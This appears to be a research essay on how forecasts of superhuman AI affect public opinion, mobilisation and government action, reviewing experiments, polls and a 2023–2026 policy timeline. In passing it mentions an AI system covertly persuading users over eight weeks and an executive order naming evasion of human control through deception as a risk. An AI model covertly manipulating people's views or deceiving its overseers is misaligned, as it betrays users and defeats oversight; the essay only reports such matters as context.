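A 2019 paper by Zhang had already reported a similar null result. Its three experiments tested whether people would change their political views if they learned how many jobs automation threatened. Participants might have blamed foreigners less, but they continued to hold anti-immigration and anti-trade views, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019). They also did not become more supportive of policies to prepare workers for future disruption, according to a summary from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Ladreit's *Automation and Public Policy Preferences* likewise found that reading a story about automation did not increase Americans' support for government intervention, and attributed this partly to their ideas of fairness.

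These experiments may mostly have asked about the wrong policies. *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (Gallego, Kuo and colleagues, 2022) found that people who worried about technology favored slowing it down, but found little evidence that worry increased demand for policies that compensate workers. Basic income and retraining both help workers, so a null result on them is weak evidence about whether the public would support slowing AI. Menon and Zhang's null result on limiting automation is more relevant and harder to explain away.

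In an experiment, Anelli and colleagues showed workers videos of a language model doing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. Watching a machine do your job is probably more convincing than reading a forecast that it will do so by 2030.

The largest experiment on the subject is by Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, who surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. A control group of 3,304 read nothing. The others read one of three statements by an invented politician:

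- The optimistic statement said that AI and automation would raise productivity and create jobs, and promised policies to promote them.
- The pessimistic statement said that they would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions, and promised to protect workers.
- The balanced statement said that the future was uncertain and promised some of both.

Participants had to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing, so inattention can't explain much of the results. In the control group, 64% thought politicians should intervene on AI and automation, and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how many percentage points each statement added or subtracted.

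| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Mentions job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |

The pessimistic statement raised support for intervention by 6.7 points, a respectable increase for three paragraphs of text. Since 64% of the control group already wanted intervention, this is equivalent to persuading nearly one in five of the rest. Much of the statement's effect on people's stated reasons came from those who had been optimistic about AI beforehand.

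But the question about intervention was very general, and the answers were harder to interpret when Battiston and colleagues asked about nine specific policies. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education, by similar amounts. If fear of job losses were the cause, the optimistic statement should not have had this effect. Perhaps hearing any politician discuss AI reminds people that the government could act on it. The clearest exception was a tax on robots, which was more popular after the pessimistic statement than after the optimistic one.

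The effects also didn't last. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no differences between the groups in demand for intervention (p = 0.80) or in support for any particular policy. A follow-up of this size would probably have detected the original 6.7-point effect if it had fully persisted, but could easily have missed a small remaining effect.

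Battiston and colleagues changed what the politician said AI would do, and Menon and Zhang changed when it would happen. Together, the two experiments suggest that the public responds more to the expected harm than to the date. An online experiment on AI and energy use by the economist Abel Brodeur and his coauthors also supports the idea that people respond to expected harm. Negative messages about AI's environmental impact increased support for regulation and reduced support for subsidizing AI-enabled technology.

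### Warnings of extinction

The forecasters discussed earlier worry more about losing control of superhuman AI than about job losses. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments on warnings about such risks, with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, others read about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and others read about AI's benefits.

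The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports that headlines about AI catastrophe increased people's fear of catastrophe but did not make them less concerned about present harms. Whichever headlines they read, people worried much more about present harms than about a future disaster.

This is good evidence against the distraction argument as it applies to ordinary readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, points out that this evidence does not settle the question for institutions. Readers' greater fear of catastrophe also does not show that they wanted the government to do more about it.

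### From worry to action

In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, the pessimistic statement increased demand for government intervention but did not make people more willing to sign a petition. According to the paper's subtitle, politicizing AI reduces the potential for mobilization, but the table shows that only the optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign. People could choose among three petitions, one matching each statement, so being willing to sign did not necessarily mean wanting AI held back. In the control group, 17% chose the pessimistic petition, 16% the balanced one and 12% the optimistic one.

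Across the whole sample, almost 43% of participants said they would sign, but only about 3% did so on Change.org. Part of this gap may be due to the design, since the polling company allowed the link only at the end of the survey. The researchers could not match signatures to the statements people had read, so the table shows only effects on intentions.

Campaigners have therefore tried to find out which warnings would get people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

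Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth. To explain this, Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger that resembles nothing in their own lives. The test did not examine these explanations.

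This kind of exercise can only rank messages against each other. Nobody had the chance to act after reading a message about existential risk. There was also no control group, so even the lowest-ranked message could make people more likely to act than no message at all. People may also be poor judges of what would move them. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected this to politics, because they saw retraining as their own responsibility. The top-ranked theme may therefore be better at winning agreement than at getting people to contact a legislator.

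A theme's average score also depends heavily on its three individual messages. The mental health theme scored badly mainly because of one message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. Without that message, its average would have been about zero, meaning that people chose the other two as the best and the worst about equally often.

Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies protest movements, set out to run a more rigorous test. In Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal, its director complained of a "mobilization gap" between the majorities who tell pollsters they are concerned about AI and the few who do anything about it. The organization published a randomized, preregistered trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. It measured how willing people were to act after they had spent time reading about particular harms from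 AI, and combined the answers into an index on which the most mobilizing harm scored 100:

| Harm | Score |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Damage to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The scores are not percentages of people who would act, so we can't tell from them whether extinction is a weak motive or just weaker than the others. But the trial also offered a real petition for AI regulation, and more than a quarter of participants signed it, compared with 3% in Battiston and colleagues' experiment. Better messages may account for only part of this difference, since the two experiments offered different petitions, in different countries, more than a year apart.

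Extinction is probably a poor theme for a mass campaign, because it came last in both tests, even though they used different methods in different countries. Job losses came first in the American test, but that test did not include environmental damage, which ranked well above job losses in the British one.

These averages are less useful for judging whether warnings of extinction can start a movement, because a movement needs a committed minority. A message that has no effect on 99% of people but persuades 1% to give up their weekends would rank very low in either test. Trippenbach and colleagues observe that early warnings of mortal danger moved people in the AI safety community to act, though they think these people are unusual.

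Politicians also have to consider how AI ranks against other issues. In May 2026 *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay on American politics, noted that AI was not yet among the twenty issues most important to the public, although as of January it was rising faster than any other. The essay argues that negative feeling about AI becomes a backlash only when people make concrete demands for punitive policies, which usually takes a long time.

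### Why are the effects so small?

One explanation is that most people already agree, so a warning can add little. In Battiston and colleagues' control group, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 64% wanted politicians to intervene. This may explain the small effects on demand for regulation in general, but not the null result on basic income. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that in surveys from 2022 and 2023, basic income was the only AI policy proposal to face strong opposition from local officials. If the public is at all similar, support for basic income had plenty of room to grow.

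Another explanation is that a single short text is too weak. The effects that Battiston and colleagues found disappeared within two months, which fits this explanation, but longer exposure does not always help. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested whether an AI system could covertly change people's opinions of basic income over two months of use, and found little effect. The comparison is imperfect because covert persuasion is different from an open warning. Still, the result suggests that opinions of basic income are hard to change by any means, which would make it a poor policy for detecting the effects of a forecast.

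Party loyalty probably explains more. The Democrats and Republicans among the local officials had similar expectations about most of AI's risks and benefits, but Democrats consistently supported more regulation. Party affiliation shaped the officials' policy preferences more than their expectations did. If ordinary voters think the same way, a forecast can change their expectations without changing the policies they support, because they take those from their party. This would explain why Menon and Zhang found more concern but no change in policy preferences.

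Distrust of forecasts may matter as well. People who doubted in 2024 that AI would cause mass job losses by 2026 had good reason to, since AI has had no large effect on employment so far. Brodeur found that it made very little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message. That comparison doesn't settle whether trust in the messenger matters, because it left out the messengers people are most likely to suspect, such as the head of an AI company. A better test of distrust would ask participants how likely they thought the forecast was to come true.

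Opinion can change quickly outside experiments. Among the Republican local officials, support for AI regulation rose from 43% in 2022 to 68% in 2023, while among Democrats it rose from 75% to 84%. Many things happened in that time, including ChatGPT becoming famous, so nobody can say what caused the change. But the 25-point rise among Republicans is nearly four times the largest effect on demand for intervention in Battiston and colleagues' experiment. People may respond much more to what they see AI do, and to what their own party's leaders say about it, than to a stranger's prediction.

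### The missing experiment

None of these experiments tested how the public responds to different dates for superhuman AI. Menon and Zhang came closest, but their forecasts were about job losses, and the policies mostly addressed unemployment. A person who learns that superintelligence may arrive in 2028 might reasonably have a strong opinion on whether companies should be allowed to build it, even if they have none on retraining.

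One study did present a scenario in which AGI arrives soon, but only to AI experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned each expert one of four readings. One was from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of AI in the near future. The others were a summary of fears about AI by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older warning by Bill Joy that focuses on other technologies, and a news article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. These texts differ in author, style and argument as well as in their dates, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of a short timeline.

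A proper test would give members of the public the same text about superhuman AI with different dates in it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point change in support for a policy that half the public favors, researchers would need about 4,400 people in each group, roughly seven times as many as Menon and Zhang had. They should ask about policies that would affect whether and when superhuman AI arrives, such as licensing, a pause or a treaty, and then offer participants a real chance to act.

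Experiments on this question would also have to measure the steps between hearing a forecast and changing one's views on policy. *The As-If Machine* (2026), an experiment on support for science funding, offers a model. Its participants spent about six minutes writing a story with an AI about how cuts to medical training had delayed their own appointment with a specialist. The researchers measured how close the problem felt separately from what people thought of the policy, so they could test whether the feeling of closeness explained the policy views. An experiment on AI timelines could do the same, and ask whether people believed the date and whether they thought anyone could still change it.

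## Does believing that AI is inevitable make people give up on governing it?

People who decide that superhuman AI is inevitable could give up on governing it in two ways. They could come to like the idea, which psychologists call rationalization, or they could still dislike it but see no point in resisting, which is resignation.

Experiments on elections, tuition fees and traffic laws suggest that people rationalize outcomes they see as inevitable, at least a little. The best description of resignation about AI comes from workshops with German teenagers. But at least two in five American adults expect superhuman AI and still want strict rules on it, so neither rationalization nor resignation can be universal.

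### Sour grapes and sweet lemons

*Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (Kay, Jimenez and Jost, 2002) tested whether people think less of a political outcome they want when it seems unlikely, like the fox in Aesop's fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. It also tested whether people talk themselves into liking an outcome they don't want but expect.

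In the week before the 2000 American presidential election, researchers surveyed 288 people at an airport, a shopping mall and a university campus in California. Each person read one of five predictions from a group of experts with an excellent record. The predictions ranged from Al Gore winning 51–43% to George W. Bush winning 51–43%. People then rated how desirable each candidate's victory would be for them.

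Republicans rated a Bush presidency as more desirable when Bush seemed more likely to win, and a Gore presidency as more desirable when Gore did. Democrats did the same for Gore, but the increase in their ratings of a Bush presidency fell just short of statistical significance (p = .07). People who supported neither party showed no clear change. Kay and colleagues think this is because people don't need to rationalize a result they don't care about.

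The predictions also told people how popular each candidate was, so some partisans may just have been following the crowd. A second experiment avoided this problem by telling 203 Stanford students that the university's trustees saw a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of a change in tuition fees. Students rated a very large change as more desirable when they were told it was more likely, whether it was an increase or a cut. The likelihood of a small change made no difference to their ratings.

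Rationalization softened students' opinions, but they still preferred cuts to increases. Rationalization may also require a big change in the odds, since other students who saw the same texts barely distinguished a 20% chance from a 50% chance.

If people respond to AI in the same way, those who fear superhuman AI should object to it slightly less as it seems more likely, and find a treaty against it slightly less attractive as the treaty seems less likely. This effect should appear only in people who care about AI, a group that excludes much of the public but includes nearly everyone who might campaign for a treaty.

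### Certain or merely likely

Other psychologists have found the opposite response, called reactance, in which people want something more when somebody tries to take it away. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, suspected that which response people have depends on how certain the restriction is. Laurin explains in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Situations They’re Stuck With* that fighting a restriction is useless if nobody can change it, but if people might beat it, wanting the forbidden thing more gives them a reason to fight.

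In their first experiment, 76 students read that lower speed limits would make cities safer. One group read nothing else. A second also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and the law would definitely take effect. A third read that the law would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Compared with the first group, students who read that the law was certain liked lower limits more, and those who read that it was only probable liked them less. Both effects came from students who drove often.

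In the second experiment, 258 Americans learned about a ban on using a phone while driving, either in the United States or in India. People said that using a phone at the wheel mattered less to them when an American ban was certain, and more when there was a chance that officials would vote it down, even a "quite small" one. A ban in India had neither effect.

These experiments were small. The first had about 25 people in each group, so a difference had to be about 0.8 standard deviations for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is a very large effect for a few sentences of text to produce. When small studies do find an effect, they tend to overestimate its size.

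The two papers' findings also differ for outcomes that are likely but not certain. Students rationalized a tuition increase that had an 80% chance of happening, but people still resisted a ban that was very likely to pass. Perhaps the students saw no way to influence the trustees, while people facing the ban thought they could still affect the vote. If so, whether people think anyone can still prevent an outcome matters more than how probable it is.

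If so, a conditional forecast of superhuman AI should provoke resistance, because the outcome might still be avoided, while a claim that it is inevitable should encourage acceptance. Two people could therefore give the same date and have opposite effects on their audience.

The analogy between lower speed limits and superhuman AI is loose, because lower speed limits have an obvious benefit that makes them easy to rationalize. Laurin and colleagues think some restrictions would be too sudden or abhorrent to rationalize, such as a government announcing that it will arrange all marriages. A machine that might kill everyone would presumably be too sudden or abhorrent as well.

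The experiments may apply better to rules on AI, because those are actual restrictions. If so, AI developers would oppose a bill most strongly while they think they can still defeat it, and find it more tolerable once they are sure it will pass.

### After a change takes effect

Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, studied three real changes to see what happens when something people expect becomes a fact. Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable* gives the sample sizes:

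- San Francisco banned plastic water bottles in 2014. Laurin surveyed 29 residents the day before and 50 the following week, and the second group viewed the ban more favorably.
- Ontario banned smoking in parks and on restaurant patios in 2015. Laurin surveyed 127 smokers two days before and another 121 two days after. The second group remembered having smoked less in those places, which would make the ban easier to bear.
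- Donald Trump became president in January 2017. Among 621 Americans whom Laurin questioned before and after the inauguration, nearly twice as many became more positive about Trump as became more negative.

The first two comparisons are between different groups of people, who may have differed from the start. This is a particular concern in San Francisco, where the samples were tiny and came through a Facebook page. The third is more convincing because it followed the same people. The improvement also appeared among those who disliked Trump's performance at the inauguration and said they had learned nothing new.

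The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* reports Laurin's conclusion that polls about a proposed change overestimate how much people will oppose it once it happens. The size of this shift in attitudes varies. *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, also from the association, notes that support for abortion rights rose in the year after the Supreme Court decided *Roe v. Wade*, but attitudes moved less after its decision on same-sex marriage.

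For AI, this would give an advantage to whichever side acts first. If a company releases a superhuman AI and nothing terrible happens soon afterward, some people who wanted to prevent it will probably come to accept it. Similarly, if a legislature passes a strict law first, some of the law's opponents will come to accept it.

So far, though, Americans have not come to like AI more as they have got used to it. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that the share who say they are angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Today's AI is not superhuman and did not arrive on a single day, so this doesn't refute Laurin, but it suggests that other influences on opinion can outweigh rationalization.

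The research on rationalization also needs more independent tests, because Kay or Laurin co-wrote all three papers and some related findings have failed to replicate. Kay and colleagues drew on the theory of cognitive dissonance, which says that people adjust their opinions to fit what they have done. Many laboratories, led by Vaidis (2024), tried to replicate one of the theory's standard experiments and failed. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, caution that this does not disprove the theory. Two preregistered Japanese experiments also failed to reproduce a related 2005 finding by Kay and others, according to FORRT's *Victim Derogation and Victim Enhancement as Alternate Routes to System Justification*, an entry in an atlas of replications. None of these replications directly tested the findings on elections, tuition or driving.

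### Resignation in German schools

*When the Future Feels Foreclosed* (Siebold, Witschas and Mühlhoff, 2026) uses the term "AI resignation" for a feeling that German pupils aged 15 to 18 expressed in workshops. The workshops, held in 2024 and 2025, covered subjects such as social media, data protection and the stories people tell about AI. Pupils repeatedly said they had little control over their lives with AI and little hope for the future. One had always wanted to be an architect but was no longer sure, "because AI will probably be able to do that soon anyways".

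The pupils were not simply against AI. Siebold and colleagues describe four ways in which it pulled them in opposite directions:

- They enjoyed apps such as TikTok but felt dependent on them, and feared that quitting would cut them off from their friends.
- ChatGPT made homework easier, but they doubted that they were learning anything. "I think we're all just getting dumber", one said.
- They set limits on their screen time, switched them off again, and blamed themselves rather than the design of the apps.
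- They had ambitions but suspected that automation, or their own old posts, would ruin them.

The idea extends earlier research on "digital resignation", which means wanting to control one's personal data but believing it impossible. Nora Draper and Joseph Turow, who coined the term, saw it as a rational response to companies with far more power than their users. Siebold and colleagues go further and argue that resignation helps make AI inevitable. When people keep using systems they distrust and stop imagining alternatives, companies can more easily claim that there are none. They also argue that resignation weakens political demands for stricter regulation.

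Workshops like these can uncover feelings that pollsters might not know to ask about, such as AI resignation, and show what those feelings are like and what people connect them with. They can't show how common the feelings are, because the pupils were not a random sample. The workshops also covered AI narratives and predictive analytics, which may have prompted some of the gloom.

The pupils' complaints also can't show that resignation changes what people want from government. They were mostly about phones, homework and careers, and a teenager who can't put down TikTok may still want parliament to regulate it. Failing to solve a problem alone might even make someone keener on a law. Siebold and colleagues cite surveys in which young Germans are more politically engaged than earlier generations.

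### Expecting superhuman AI and wanting rules

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, commissioned a survey of 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. In *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the polling firm Bryson Gillette reported that 67% thought people would develop superhuman AI, 23% thought government or technical obstacles would prevent it, and the rest were unsure. Yet the institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development of advanced AI and 12% opposed strong regulation. Sixty-four percent supported an "immediate pause" until developers prove the technology safe.

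If 67% expect superhuman AI and 73% want heavy regulation, at least 40% must hold both views, since 67 + 73 − 100 = 40. By the same reasoning, at least 31% both expect superhuman AI and want an immediate pause.

Bryson Gillette refers to the "perceived inevitability" of AI, but the survey asked what people expected, not whether anyone could prevent it. About half of respondents expected companies to develop advanced AI quickly, with minimal safeguards. That expectation may reflect a low opinion of politicians more than a belief about technology.

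If expecting superhuman AI made people give up, the groups that expect it most should be the least cautious. In this survey they were the most cautious. Bryson Gillette sorted people by how accurately they could say what AI can already do:

| Knowledge of AI's abilities | Expect superhuman AI | Expect somebody or something to prevent it | Want it never, or only once shown to be safe |
|---|---|---|---|
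| High | 77% | 15% | 72% |
| Moderate | 66% | 24% | 64% |
| Low | 54% | 31% | 49% |

This is some evidence against widespread resignation, but it isn't strong. Knowing more about AI could make people both more confident that superhuman AI is coming and more worried about it, and the added worry could hide any discouragement caused by expecting it. The institute could check this by comparing people who know the same amount about AI but differ in how confident they are that superhuman AI is coming.

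The wording probably also influenced the results. Respondents first read a definition of superhuman AI as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". They also read that Meta and OpenAI intended to build it, that many researchers thought it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, and that supporters expected enormous benefits while critics warned of extreme risks. This text was fairly balanced on whether superhuman AI would be good, but it gave people more reasons to expect it than to doubt it.

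"Slow, heavily regulated" combines two ideas, so someone who wants strict rules and fast progress has no good answer to choose. People could also support more than one approach. Among those who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development and an even larger share supported heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both.

The Future of Life Institute published the poll alongside a call to prohibit superintelligence. In *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, says that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That figure seems to include everyone except the 5% who wanted AI "as quickly as possible". If so, it includes people who were undecided and the roughly 11% who were happy for companies to develop superhuman AI through normal business processes.

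### Polls in 2026

Pollsters that don't campaign on AI have found similar support for rules. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026), 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Given four options on pace, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until somebody can evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

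Bryson Gillette polled 1,000 registered voters at about the same time. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI and 61% thought people would keep little or no control over it. The 61% are not necessarily resigned, because someone can expect people to lose control of such an AI once it exists and still believe that they can refuse to build it.

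American voters overwhelmingly think AI is moving too fast for the government to regulate properly, and this belief has spread since 2023, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, which cites a January Fox News poll. But in May, 77% of voters told Fox News that it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, according to Balara (2026), *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*.

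An October poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC found the same combination of views. Eight in ten adults thought the government should prioritize keeping AI under human control (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026), but they had little confidence in either party to manage AI (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026).

These answers are consistent with each other. Suppose a voter thinks a strict law has only a 20% chance of working. She should still tell a pollster that she supports it, because answering takes almost no effort and a 20% chance is better than none. Whether she would spend an evening campaigning for the law also depends on how likely she thinks her own effort is to help pass it, and for most people that likelihood is very low.

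Polls show that most people still want rules for AI, but these people may well no longer expect to get them, so the polls can't rule out resignation.

### When alarm leads to action

Health researchers have long studied why some frightening messages lead people to act and others don't. In a 1965 experiment, Howard Leventhal and his colleagues gave Yale students booklets about tetanus. The more frightening version made students more likely to say they wanted a vaccination, but not more likely to get one. More students got vaccinated when the warning came with a campus map showing the health center and a request to plan when to go. About 28% of these students got the injection, compared with about 3% of those who received only a warning. The map and plan did not work without a warning, so some fear seems to have been necessary too.

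In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed that people judge a threat in two steps. They first ask how serious it is and whether it could affect them. If it worries them enough, they ask whether any response would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy). If both answers are yes, they try to reduce the danger. Otherwise they try to reduce their fear, for example by avoiding the subject or deciding that the experts exaggerate.

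Later evidence supports the first half of this theory better than the second. A 2015 meta-analysis by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, covering more than 27,000 people, found that frightening messages worked better when they told people what to do, but found no conditions in which they reliably backfired. A warning about AI that offers no remedy may be less effective rather than drive people into denial.

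Most of this research concerns threats that people can deal with on their own, by getting vaccinated or giving up smoking. People can't protect themselves from superhuman AI individually. To act, they have to believe that a law would work, that their government could pass and enforce it, and that people like them can influence the government. Claims that AI is inevitable undermine the first belief. Distrust of politicians undermines the other two, so someone who completely rejects those claims may still do nothing.

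This suggests that campaigners should pair each warning with a specific law and an easy way to support it. The British trial in which more than a quarter of participants signed a petition for AI regulation is consistent with this advice but did not test it.

Harvard Kennedy School's *Paralysis through optimism* describes research suggesting that people may also do less when they believe the future will turn out as they want. A voter who sees that three-quarters of the country wants AI regulation might conclude that it will come without her help. She would then be as inactive as someone who had despaired, and researchers could not tell the two apart from a survey of political activity alone.

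### An experiment on inevitability

To isolate the effect of believing that superhuman AI is inevitable, an experiment has to change whether people think it can be prevented while keeping everything else the same. The experiments on dates and risk messages did not do this. Making the forecast more confident would not be enough either, because a confident forecast may still depend on governments doing nothing.

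Everyone in the experiment could read that superhuman AI would be dangerous and will almost certainly arrive by 2035 if governments do nothing. Three versions of the text would then differ only in what happens if the major powers make a determined effort to prevent it:

- Preventable: the chance of arrival by 2035 falls to 20%.
- Barely preventable: it falls to 90%.
- Inevitable: superhuman AI arrives by 2035 anyway.

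The researchers would first check whether people believed the text. Then they would measure how desirable people find superhuman AI, whether they support an international ban on it, whether they support measures that would help even if it arrives (such as emergency plans and outside safety tests), and whether they sign a real petition for those measures.

Support for the ban would be the least informative measure, since people who stop supporting a ban because they have read that bans can't work are reasoning sensibly from what they were told. Emergency plans, however, are just as useful if superhuman AI is inevitable, and arguably more so. It would be resignation if the "inevitable" version lowered support for those plans or made people less willing to sign, and rationalization if it made superhuman AI seem more desirable.

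The middle version would help settle the disagreement between the two rationalization papers. If people rationalize whatever seems likely, superhuman AI should seem more desirable in the "barely preventable" version than in the "preventable" one. If they rationalize only what seems certain, it should seem more desirable only in the "inevitable" version.

Half of each group could also read about a case in which public pressure changed a government's policy on a technology. If people fail to act because they feel powerless, reading about the case should increase signatures without changing their beliefs about AI.

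Researchers would need about 1,570 people for each version, or 4,700 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two versions on a measure that half the public supports. Detecting whether the story about public pressure works better in one version than another would take several times as many. Researchers should also question everyone again a few months later, because the effects that Battiston and colleagues found disappeared within about two months.

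## Have governments acted as the forecasts grew shorter?

Governments have acted on AI several times since 2023, but their actions have not followed changes in the forecasts. The United States turned away from regulation in early 2025, shortly before the *AI 2027* scenario appeared. It began to return to regulation in the spring of 2026, after an AI model proved alarmingly good at hacking. Officials sometimes cite forecasts to argue for racing as well as for restraint.

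| Period | Forecasts and warnings | Political acts |
|---|---|---|
| March–November 2023 | Open letter asks for a six-month pause. Researchers and executives warn of extinction. | Biden signs an executive order on AI. Twenty-eight countries and the EU sign the Bletchley Declaration. |
| January–July 2025 | *AI 2027* appears. | Trump revokes Biden's order. The Senate votes 99–1 against barring state AI laws. |
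| October–December 2025 | Open letter asks for a ban on superintelligence. The AI Futures Project moves its dates later. | Trump orders federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws. |
| April–July 2026 | The AI Futures Project moves its dates earlier. AI company employees ask for tools to slow AI down. | Trump signs an order on access to new models. The Commerce Department makes Anthropic withdraw two models. |
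| September 2026 | Anthropic's chief executive calls for a slowdown. | Six companies sign a voluntary accord at the White House. |
| November 2026 | The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. | Democrats win both houses of Congress. |

The order of events can rule out some causes. METR published its report on Anthropic on 5 November 2026, two days after the midterm elections, so neither the report nor the 2027 forecasts that relied on it can have influenced the vote. Showing that a forecast caused a later act is much harder, because a third event may have caused both. When a company releases a startling new model, forecasters bring their dates forward and officials get worried, but the officials might have worried just as much without the forecasts.

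Better evidence is scarce, but it includes officials who give a forecast as a reason for acting and laws with provisions that make sense only if lawmakers expected much stronger AI.

### Bletchley

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. Elon Musk, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among the first 1,100 people to sign, according to ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development*. No leading lab paused, and no government imposed a moratorium.

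Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that the heads of the leading labs signed this statement, which called for no restrictions, while Musk was the only AI company leader to sign the pause letter. Neither text gave a date for superhuman AI.

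In a speech on 26 October 2023, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the second statement and said that in the most extreme cases humanity could lose control of a superintelligence. But he said Britain would not rush to regulate, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet fully understand. Instead, he set up an institute to test AI models, and the following week he hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park.

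The countries that signed the summit's declaration, including the United States and China, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and said that AI's "rapid and uncertain rate of change" made it especially urgent to understand the risks. The declaration created no legal duties. President Biden had gone further two days earlier, with an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. The order lists evading human control through deception among the dangers such a model might pose, which suggests that the administration expected models more capable than the chatbots of 2023.

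Support for regulating AI also rose among local elected officials in the US, from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023, according to *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*. The share who thought AI's overall effect up to 2100 would be negative rose from 35% to 55%. The 2023 survey ran in May and June, soon after the pause letter and around the time of the extinction statement, though the researchers note that many analysts attribute the wider surge in regulation to ChatGPT.

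Legislators introduced far more AI bills than they passed. State lawmakers introduced 191 in 2023, more than five times as many as in 2022, and enacted 14. Members of Congress introduced 181, about twice as many as the year before, but passed no comprehensive AI law.

### Vance and *AI 2027*

Competition was already a theme of American AI policy before President Trump returned to office. On 14 January 2025, Vice President Harris welcomed an executive order meant to get data centers and power plants built. In *Statement by Vice President Harris on the Executive Order* (Harris, 2025), she recalled representing the United States at the 2023 summit and called it "imperative" that the country remain the global leader on AI.

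Six days later Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order. In February the new vice president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, approved of the change, saying in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) that Vance had sought to refocus the conversation "from safety to opportunity".

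In May 2025 Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*. Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI became dangerous, and Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. This is some of the clearest evidence that a forecast with specific dates reached a senior official, but it did not persuade him to support regulation. The forecast probably didn't cause his support for racing ahead on AI either, since he had given his Paris speech two months before *AI 2027* came out.

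The next month Jack Clark of Anthropic told a House committee on competition with China that he expected truly transformative AI by about the end of 2026, and he argued for federal rules. The hearing, titled "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead", was about how to win that competition, though some members also asked about losing control of advanced AI.

### The 99–1 vote

On 1 July 2025, six days after Clark testified, the Senate removed from Trump's tax and spending bill a provision that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for ten years. According to *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, by Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, states that passed AI regulations would have lost access to $500 million in federal funds for broadband and AI infrastructure. Many state officials opposed the provision, including 17 Republican governors. In a national poll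 the researchers ran in April, 58% of Americans wanted the government to regulate AI strictly.

The senators agreed less than the margin suggests. Many Republicans had backed some version of the provision until a compromise collapsed the night before the vote. Even Ted Cruz, its main champion, then voted to remove it.

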